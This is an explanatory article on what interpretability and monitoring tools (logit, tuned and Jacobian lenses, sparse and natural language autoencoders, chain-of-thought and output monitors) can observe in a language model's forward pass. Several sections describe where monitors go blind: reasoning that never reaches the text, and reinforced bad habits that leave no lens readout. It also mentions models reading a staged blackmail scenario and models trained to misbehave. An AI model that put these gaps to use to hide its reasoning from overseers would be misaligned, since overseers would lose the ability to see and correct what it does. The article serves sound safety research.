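# What interpretability and monitoring tools can observe at different stages of a language model's forward pass

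## The forward pass and the points where it can be read

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next piece. A program picks one piece, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Chatbots and software agents both run on this loop. The network computes with long lists of numbers whose meanings no programmer specified, so a developer cannot look in the code to find out why a model gave some answer or whether it is about to do harm. Interpretability is the research field that tries to read those numbers. Monitoring is the more practical job of watching a model at work and raising an alarm based on those numbers or the model's output. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which have only a few natural places where a tool can take a reading, and what the tool can find depends a good deal on the place.

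### From a prompt to an answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, includes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model continues the sentence with "8", and the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units in the model's vocabulary. Suppose each of the eleven words here is one token. An embedding table then replaces each token with a vector, which is hundreds of numbers long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. At this stage there are eleven vectors, one per position, and the vector at "webs" encodes little more than which token it is.

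The layers that follow do not replace these vectors. They add to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream, and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. After $L$ layers it holds

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the two parts of layer $\ell$, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). GPT-3, a large model of 2020, has 96 such layers. The value of the stream at one layer and one position is an activation. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

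Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a set of weights $A_{ij}$, which set how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream at $i$. It can draw only on the current and earlier positions. The answer to the spider question has to come from the last position, "is". That token contains no information about legs or webs, so those words can influence the answer only through attention. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units (typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions), applies a nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the stream.

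The activations in the intermediate layers contain a representation of "spider". Some combination of attention heads and MLPs computed it from "animal that spins webs", but detecting the representation does not show which ones.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at "is" into logits, one score per vocabulary token. A softmax function exponentiates the scores and scales the results to sum to one, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The program samples a token from these probabilities, most likely "8", and the forward pass is over.

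### Depth in the network and position in the text

"Stage" can mean how deep the computation is within one forward pass, or how far the model has progressed through the text over many passes. The two are easy to confuse, and the difference affects what we can conclude from a tool's output.

Once the program has picked "8", the next pass runs on twelve tokens. This pass and every later one reuse the key-value cache, which Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes as a store of attention data from earlier tokens. The keys determine how much weight a position gets, and the values are what an attention head copies from it. The cached activations and the sampled token enter the next pass at different layers. A key or value from layer 20 is available only to layer 20's attention at later positions, and through it to the layers above, while the sampled token enters at the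 bottom and goes through every layer.

If a transformer is drawn with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top, information inside it can move right or up but never down. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, it can return to lower layers only through the written token. This route carries little information, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17 bits, while the vector used to produce it has thousands of numbers.

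This is why models that solve hard problems write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer. A chain of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, each using the earlier tokens as input. A single activation can't be expected to contain a page of argument, but a short inference, such as working out that the animal that spins webs is a spider and so has eight legs, fits inside one pass and need not appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues argue that sufficiently long serial reasoning must pass through the text at some point, but they caution that the text may hold only the harmless-looking part of the reasoning and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

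In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how much can happen between one written token and the next. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each on at most two numbers, without a readable intermediate step. For Google's open model Gemma 3 1B, they calculate an upper bound of $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ steps, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text adds only eight steps, and the bound is 4,490 at the maximum length. The 27-billion-parameter version has a bound of 11,662. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) use a more specific rule for what counts as readable, under which an ordinary chain of thought qualifies even if reinforcement learning has made it hard to follow. They find that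 across open-weight models the depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

The text-diffusion model DiffusionGemma refines its text over repeated steps rather than writing one token after another. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the bound on its unwritten depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma model if the intermediate states are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. The measure's reliability therefore depends on judging correctly whether those states can be read.

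A looped transformer sends a token through the same layers more than once within a pass. Nanbeige4.2-3B, one of Raschka's examples, runs its 22 layers twice, which gives 44 layers' worth of computation before each token. It still writes tokens, and each loop keeps its own cache entries. (If the early loops on a new token could read what the late loops had cached for older ones, information would have a way down that bypassed the text, and the unwritten path would grow with the length of the text.)

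OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly also loops some of its layers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that OpenAI researchers responded by saying they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka notes, however, that the design has not been officially confirmed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

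How well a model reasons without writing anything down depends on more than its depth. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models which predict text better also reason better this way, and they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models scale. When Astra was released, Pachocki named activation monitoring as one possible remedy, according to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

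### Where the tools attach

| Place on the path | What is there | Tools that read it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer and position | One activation vector | Lenses, which turn it into a ranked list of words; autoencoders, which rewrite it as a few concepts or a passage of text; probes, small classifiers that score it for one label |
| Links between layers and positions | The effect of one internal concept on another | Attribution graphs |
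| End of one pass | Logits for every possible next token | Direct inspection of the probabilities |
| The text after many passes | Written reasoning, answers, commands to other software | Output-level monitors: people, text classifiers, other language models |

Lenses, autoencoders and probes are activation-level tools, and each reading covers a single cell of the grid. A circuit-level tool covers many cells at once, but its account is incomplete. The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) hold the attention weights fixed, so they show what information moved between positions but not why. The tools in the last two rows of the table are output-level. They can be used without interpreting activations, but they miss anything that never reached the output.

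### Why activations are hard to read

An obvious plan would be to look at the numbers in an activation one at a time and find the one for "spider". It fails because concepts do not generally have a number each. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work from the hypothesis that a network represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in activation space. An activation is then a weighted sum

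$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, anyone who knew the directions could read each feature off cleanly. But a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ such directions, and a language model needs many more concepts than that. What it can do is use directions that are *almost* at right angles and put up with some interference. This is superposition.

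"Toy Models of Superposition" includes a small example that packs five features into two dimensions. Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, a reading along either neighbour gives 0.31, and the two far directions give −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.19 because they partly cancel, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads 0.62. The same filter then removes both active features and leaves only feature 2.

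So the scheme works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. In the toy networks, superposition appeared when the training data was sparse and went away when it was dense. According to the paper, it is unclear how far this carries over to real networks. Later results are at least consistent with it. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in their method only about a hundred are active at a typical token. Researchers don't know the feature directions in advance, so each activation-level tool has its own way of estimating them.

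### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

If a tool finds "spider" in the middle layers, reading alone cannot show whether the model is computing with it or whether it is a by-product that nothing later depends on.

Researchers settle it by changing the activation and letting the pass run on. Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ with some strength $\alpha$, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. Ablation removes whatever part of $h$ lies along $v$:

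$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

A swap removes one concept and adds another at matching strength. In *Verbalizable Representations*, swapping "spider" for "ant", with nothing else altered, changed the model's answer from "8" to "6".

The "ant" direction might partly encode "6", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer directly. To check, the team compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer across a set of such questions. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers, which is hard to explain if both worked through the answer.

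The same study shows that information can be present in the activations without being used for the task. The researchers gave the model Spanish passages with various tasks. "Spanish" was readable in the activations at similar rates across the tasks, so a lens reading alone would not have shown which tasks used it. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations, the model's answer changed to French when it was asked to name the language, and from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones.

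To write Spanish, the model must have had information about the language in some other form that the swap did not change. A failed intervention rules out one direction as the cause, but the cause could still be elsewhere in the activation. Successful interventions also need careful interpretation, because a strong enough one can produce activations that the model would never have reached by itself.

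### Scoring a monitor

Suppose a monitor scores ten transcripts for suspicion between 0 and 1, and we want to know how often it is right. Four of the transcripts are bad, with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35. The other six are harmless, with scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The bad case scores higher in all but three of them, where bad scores of 0.60 and 0.35 are below a harmless score of 0.70, and the bad score of 0.35 is also below a harmless score of 0.40. The AUROC is therefore 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

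An alarm also needs a threshold. At 0.5, the monitor catches three of the four bad cases and flags one of the six harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 17 percent. At 0.75, it flags no harmless cases but catches only two of the bad ones. The AUROC is 0.875 at both thresholds because it depends only on how the monitor ranks the cases.

False positives are usually the main problem for a monitor on live traffic. A monitor that flags one in six harmless requests raises about 167,000 false alarms per million. Even a monitor with an excellent AUROC can raise too many. If one in a hundred harmless requests scores above every bad request and the rest score below every bad request, the AUROC is 0.99, but catching even one bad request means flagging 10,000 of every million harmless ones.

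## Reading words off each layer: the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5

A lens produces a ranked list of words by applying the unembedding, the last step of the forward pass, to an activation from an earlier layer. Lenses differ in what they do to the activation before this step. This matters because the direction that represents "spider" halfway through the network may not be the direction that makes the model write "spider" at the end.

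### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens leaves the activation as it is and computes

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies before unembedding. Close to the output this is a fair approximation, since each layer only adds to the residual stream and most of the final sum is already there. Further from the output, the list fills up with noise.

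The tuned lens is meant to compensate for the missing layers. Researchers fit a matrix $A_\ell$ and a bias $b_\ell$ for each layer, so that unembedding $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ predicts the model's final output as closely as possible. This training target can hide intermediate steps. For the spider prompt, the final output is "8", so the fitting favours a map that gives "8" as early as possible, and "spider" ranks lower. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the lenses on a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is "Mars". The tuned lens returned "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network onwards. In the first third of the network, its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the bias, which is the same for every input.

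The Jacobian lens, which the same study introduced in July 2026, replaces the fitted map with a measured one. Suppose we change the activation at position $t$ very slightly and let the pass continue. The final vectors at $t$ and at all later positions shift a little too, and for a small enough change the shift is a linear function of it. The Jacobian is the matrix of that function. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how far coordinate $i$ of the final vector moves per unit of change in coordinate $j$ of the activation. The lens uses an average of these matrices:

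$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t,\;t' \ge t}{\text{average}}\;\; \frac{\partial\, h_L(t')}{\partial\, h_\ell(t)}$$

Here $h_L(t')$ is the final vector at position $t'$, and $p$ stands for the prompt. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. The readout is then

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a lens vector, the direction that makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to write a particular token now or later. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers computed the Jacobian only up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the lists noisier.

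The lens averages Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes an activation's general tendency to bring up a word with the activation's specific use in that prompt.

### An example with two dimensions and three tokens

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in the unembedding matrix are $(1, 0)$ for "spider", $(0, 1)$ for "oven" and $(-1, -1)$ for "eight". At some middle layer, the model stores "spider" along the second axis, and the activation is $h = (0, 2)$. We leave out the normalisation.

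The logit lens multiplies $h$ by the three rows and gets 0 for "spider", 2 for "oven" and −2 for "eight". After the softmax, "oven" has 87 percent of the probability. This result is meaningless because the second axis stands for "oven" only at the end of the network.

To build a Jacobian lens, we measure the Jacobian on ten prompts. On nine of them the later layers just exchange the two axes, so a larger second coordinate leads to more "spider". The tenth prompt asks how many legs the animal has, and there the later layers turn "spider" into "eight". The matrices are

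$$J_{1\text{–}9} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{10} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar{J} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.7 \\ 1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Applying the average $\bar{J}$ to $h$ gives $(1.4, -0.2)$. The scores are now 1.4 for "spider", −0.2 for "oven" and −1.2 for "eight", which gives "spider" a probability of 78 percent. If we had used only the tenth prompt, the result would have been $(-4, -2)$ and "eight" would have scored 6. The lens would then have skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

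### Why the Jacobian does better

Anthropic invited outside experts to review the study and published their reviews as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the method and attributes the tuned lens's weakness to regression. A regression from a middle layer to the last one predicts what the model will probably represent at the end. If the middle layer represents basketball, the prediction also includes everything that later layers tend to compute from basketball. The Jacobian lens instead measures the effect of a tiny change in the middle layer, which is too small to set off that further computation.

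Nanda also explains why it helps to count effects on later tokens. By the time a model has processed "Michael Jordan", it has already retrieved "basketball", but "basketball" is an unlikely next word, so a lens based only on the next word will tend to miss it. Consistent with this, he notes that when the researchers counted only the effect on the current token, the Jacobian lens recovered known intermediate words only slightly better than the logit lens did.

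For that test, the researchers used six sets of prompts with a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens performed best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and word associations, and large on the other four sets, which included poetry and arithmetic with several operations. The tuned lens performed worst, and recovered almost nothing on poetry and word associations. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word from the activation changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

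The logit lens is still useful. The study found that it captures much of the same content in the later layers, and it takes no computation to build. Building the Jacobian lens takes one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream for every prompt, but this is done only once per model. Ten prompts were enough for it to beat the other two lenses. Once it is built, a reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

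### What appears at which depth

The researchers took readings at 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and gave each layer's depth as a percentage of the model's total depth. In roughly the first 38 percent, the lists of words are mostly noise. From about 38 to 92 percent, they contain words for concepts that the model may never write, and these words often persist over many positions. In the last few layers, the top word is the next token. The researchers call the middle band the workspace, after a theory in neuroscience in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once.

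Four statistics mark out the bands:

| Statistic | Before about 38% | About 38% to 92% | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a top lens word is the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the lens scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How long the top word persists across neighbouring positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the lens vectors occupy | Small | Most of them | Rises a little further |

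Excess kurtosis measures how far a few words score above the rest of the vocabulary. It is zero if the scores form an ordinary bell curve, in which case the top word leads only by chance. Persistence separates lasting concepts from words tied to a single token, and the researchers compared it with its value after shuffling the positions. The fourth statistic describes the lens itself rather than a particular reading. In the early layers, the lens vectors for tens of thousands of tokens lie in a small part of the space, so they barely distinguish one word from another.

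The boundaries are less exact than the percentages suggest. With 25 layers, neighbouring readings are about four percentage points apart, and the study notes that this spacing makes the transitions look sharper than they are. It also describes its choice of the upper boundary as somewhat post hoc, since the next token sometimes appears in the middle band too. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, consciousness researcher Erik Hoel objects that the three-part structure exists only because the researchers decided not to count layers where the readout matches the output. He also cites an outside engineer's early analysis of open-source models, which compared the geometry of the lens vectors between layers and found no sharp division into three blocks. Hoel does not want to rely heavily on that analysis, and his main target is the comparison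 with consciousness, which the readings do not depend on. An auditor should still measure the boundaries again for another model rather than reuse the figures of 38 and 92 percent.

### Nine, then seven

The clearest example of unspoken content is mental arithmetic. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on evaluating 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They then read the lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly". In the lower part of the middle band, the lists contained "arithmetic" and "math". Higher up, they contained "nine", and above that "seven", along with "answer" and "equals". In the last layers, "edly", the token that finishes the word, replaced all of these. The model output only the copied sentence, so the text showed no sign of the calculation.

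Without any instruction, the target almost never appeared in the lists. But on this task and a similar one, in which the model had to hold an item such as a fruit in mind, mentioning the target in the prompt made it appear nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the target hardly reduced how often it appeared. A word in the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model is deliberately working on something, since the prompt may only have primed the word.

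The order of the steps is better supported. The researchers gave the larger model Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". In the lens's output, 21 reached the top of the list at 71 percent depth, 42 about eight points later, and the answer 49 only in the final layers. They then checked this order without the lens. They averaged the activations over many prompts in which the intermediate value was 21, did the same for another value, and added the difference to the activation at a single layer to replace 21 with the other value. Replacing 21 changed the model's answer only around 71 percent depth, replacing 42 only around 79 percent, and replacing 49 only near the end. So each number appeared in the lens's output at about the depth where the model was using it.

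### Testing the lower boundary without the lens

All four statistics come from the lens, and so they can't show whether the change at 38 percent is in the model or in the tool. To find out, the researchers looked for a change at that depth by other means. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two country names, made by mixing the embeddings:

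$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each layer they measured how far along the line from the pure-B activation to the pure-A activation the blended one lay:

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h(\alpha)-h(0)) \cdot (h(1)-h(0))}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}$$

This share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. If a layer only passes the blend along, the share should rise smoothly with $\alpha$, as it did in the early layers. From about 38 percent depth onwards, the share stayed near 0 or near 1 and switched abruptly at some value of $\alpha$. Even with the most ambiguous blend, most individual sentences ended up near one country or the other in the middle layers.

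This is good evidence that the model's processing changes at around the depth where the lens starts to work. The change is spread over a range of depths, however. The range of $\alpha$ over which the switch happens narrowed steeply between about 21 and 42 percent depth, so much of the change takes place below the boundary.

The study leaves open whether an empty early readout means that there is nothing to read or that the lens fails to pick it up. Early layers may contain only low-level material, such as parts of speech, that the model has not yet turned into anything it could put into words. Or they may already hold content the model could put into words, but in a form that the averaged Jacobian can't translate, since it has to stand in for more layers there than anywhere else. The blending experiment does rule out that the early layers are empty of information. Their activations closely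 follow the mixture of the two countries, and when the name is not blended, the country's word starts to appear in the lens after only a few layers. An auditor should therefore treat a blank list from the first third of the network as a missing measurement rather than a clean result.

### How much of an activation the lens accounts for

The lens produces a ranked list of words for any activation, even one that contains none of them. To count how many words an activation contains, the researchers approximated it as closely as possible with a weighted sum of a few lens vectors, allowing no negative weights. They call the set of all activations that such sums can produce the J-space. They kept adding lens vectors until another one improved the fit by less than a random direction would, which typically happened at about 25 vectors in the middle band. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages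 in Activation Space* (2026) uses the same decomposition to find which words a given direction disposes a model to say.

Those 25 vectors never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. The lens therefore leaves most of an activation unlabeled. Some of the rest is probably bookkeeping. When the researchers compared the lens with a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary of features, they found that many features outside the J-space dealt with things like page numbers in citations or the loop variable in code.

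A set of 25 vectors can represent fewer than 25 ideas. In the external commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note that 25 is well above the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory, and suggest that several tokens may describe one object. A test with word lists supports this. As Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the readouts from the whole middle band contained only about six of the words it had read at any moment, and those from any single layer contained only one or two. With a list of 80 related words, nearly all of them appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it had not reached yet. After the single word "shark", the lens returned "whale", "ocean" and "submarine".

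"Submarine" in the readout didn't mean that the model had read about a submarine or was going to write about one, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the lens as a detector. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a word that appears in the readout this way as being on the model's mind. The formula supports the narrower claim that activations like this one tend to make the word more likely, averaged over many contexts.

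The lens can also name only concepts that have a single token. "Blackmail" takes more than one in Claude's vocabulary, so it appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". The researchers also tested an extension called the template lens, which they built by averaging the model's activations just before each of about 12,700 common words. It recovers long words about as well as short ones, but sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Neither the Jacobian lens nor the template lens shows how concepts relate to each other, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show that the spider has eight legs.

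### Does the model use the part that the lens can name?

Because the J-space holds so little of the activation, the researchers tested whether it influences what the model does or is only a side effect. They split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped each part separately.

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. To get a representation of, say, rugby without using the lens, they recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The best combination of 16 lens vectors accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in a typical representation. They then replaced the item the model had picked with another, using either the part of the representation that the lens vectors accounted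 for or the remainder, and scaled all the changes to the same size. They counted a swap as successful if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers.

- Swapping the lens vectors themselves succeeded in 88 percent of trials.
- Swapping the part of the representation inside the J-space succeeded in 59 percent.
- Swapping the part outside it succeeded in 5 percent.

The remaining 5 percent also seems to work through the J-space, because it fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every later layer.

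This test is somewhat circular. Lens vectors are by definition the directions that make the model say certain words, so we would expect them to control which word it says. A second test avoids most of this problem because the model never writes the swapped concept. On 90 two-step questions, the researchers swapped the unspoken middle step and checked whether the top answer changed to match, a stricter criterion than the top five. Swapping the part inside the J-space succeeded in 61 percent of trials, and swapping the part outside succeeded in 28 percent. The latter rate fell to 6 percent when the lens coordinates were held fixed.

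In another experiment, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another and asked four different questions about each. Swapping countries gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 cases, but swapping number words gave it in none of 48. The failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept had a weak lens coordinate before the swap. For small numbers, the model may compute outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for the number tokens, but the study doesn't establish which.

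### What goes on outside the J-space

The previous section described how swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers to questions about a passage but left it writing fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage broken into lines of equal width and asked it to continue. To break its own lines at the right place, the model has to keep track of how many characters a line holds. It did so about correctly, but no numbers appeared in the lens anywhere in the prompt, whereas the word "Spanish" had been visible in the earlier experiment. Swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties also made no difference to where the lines broke. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, number tokens appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". The same swap now changed the answer to "65".

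The model therefore had the count in both cases, but only the question made the model represent it in a form the lens could detect. The researchers describe the processing that bypasses the J-space as automatic. They also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance fell much less on problems the model solved in writing than on those it had to solve silently.

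This is probably the most serious gap for monitoring. The lens did show words such as "fake" while Sonnet 4.5 read a staged blackmail scenario, and words related to deception in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. But in those cases the model was in some sense weighing up its situation. According to the study, a bad habit that training has reinforced often enough might run as automatically as line breaking does, and leave nothing in the readout. The study offers no way to predict which tasks will involve the J-space.

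### How far to trust a reading

Nanda is persuaded by the study's central claim that a model keeps intermediate results in a shared format that many of its parts can use, and that the lens gives partial access to it. He reproduced the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. But on some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the middle step of a question and swapping the answer worked about equally well, without the difference in depth that the researchers had found in Sonnet 4.5.

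He is more cautious about practical use. He expects the lens to be moderately helpful for suggesting hypotheses to an auditor, but wouldn't be surprised if it contributed nothing to a given investigation. He thinks it will miss important things and produce many false positives, either because the method makes errors or because people read too much into a list of words. He adds that hardly any existing interpretability technique does better. Neither he nor the study gives an error rate for ordinary use. The study reports only that most lists from the middle band make sense and that some don't, for reasons its researchers don't know.

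Nanda also distinguishes between finding the variables in a computation and finding the algorithm that produces them, and says the lens finds variables. The sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 is an example. On Sonnet 4.5, the lens picked out 21, 42, 49 and "doubled". When the researchers swapped "doubled" for "tripled", the answer became 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But when they swapped the lens coordinates of 4 or 17, the answer stayed the same. The model had evidently added the two numbers outside the J-space, and the lens showed the total but not how the model reached it.

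## Explaining one activation: sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders

The 25 or so words that the Jacobian lens can find in an activation explain at most about a tenth of its variance. An autoencoder is meant to account for much more. It has an encoder, which turns an input into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code alone. Researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt input as close to the original as possible. If the code could be any list of numbers, it could just be a copy of the activation, which would explain nothing, so researchers restrict it to a form that people can read. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the code is a short list of features from a large dictionary, and in a natural language autoencoder (NLA), it is a few short passages of English.

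For both, the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt copy, and $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the copy is no better than guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means the copy is perfect. At 0.7, the squared error is 30 percent of what guessing the average would give.

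### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature in its dictionary and then adds up the features' directions:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h + c_i), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

The encoder takes a reading along $e_i$, shifts it by $c_i$ and sets negative results to zero, like the filter in the earlier example of five features in two dimensions. In an SAE, training finds the directions and the shifts by minimising

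$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert w_i \rVert$$

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, with $\lambda$ setting how much it counts. The factor $\lVert w_i \rVert$ stops the SAE from dodging the penalty by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening $w_i$ to match.

To see why the penalty leads to short lists, suppose an activation is one unit long and points in the "spider" direction. The SAE could represent it as one "spider" feature at strength 1, or as two features, 45 degrees to either side, at strength 0.71 each. Both reproduce the activation exactly, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the single feature and $1.41\lambda$ for the pair. The penalty also makes every strength slightly too low. If a concept's true strength is $c$, the value of $f$ that minimises $(c-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $c - \lambda/2$,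 so a concept weaker than $\lambda/2$ is left off the list.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations.

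A feature can be strongly active without having much effect on the model's output. The researchers gave the model the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and switched off each active feature in turn. The two that did most to make it answer "sad" rather than "happy" were a feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness. When the researchers instead ranked features by average strength, ignoring those that respond to the start of any text, the feature for wanting to be alone still came first, but features for the words "be" and "alone" came next.

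### How features get their labels, and what the dictionary lacks

Training produces directions without names, so researchers usually name a feature by having a language model read the passages that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common. This works well for a feature like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but the label can mislead in several ways.

- Many features can fit one label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that an accurate description of what a feature responds to may not identify that feature. It also cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised networks got labels that scored about as well as those from real ones.
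- A feature may stay silent on text that fits its label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 but which had a sensitivity of zero on newly written examples. For three of them, the way the new passages began may be to blame.
- A feature can have arbitrary exceptions, on which some other feature activates instead. *DECODE* (2026) describes this problem, known as feature absorption, and notes that checking features one at a time does not reveal it. A "spider" feature might, say, respond to every spider except tarantulas.

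The dictionary also has gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest SAE. Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it occurred in the training text. The researchers estimate that representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with about a billion working features. Their largest SAE had about 12 million, because the rest of its 34 million features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

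The rebuilt activation can contain information that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but an auditor who searched the feature labels for "New York City" would find nothing.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) replaced the sparse autoencoder's dictionary with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model being studied.

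The encoder is called the activation verbalizer. It is prompted to describe a vector, with a placeholder token in the prompt where the vector should go. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the placeholder's embedding, so it enters at the network's input as a word's embedding would. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, together called an explanation.

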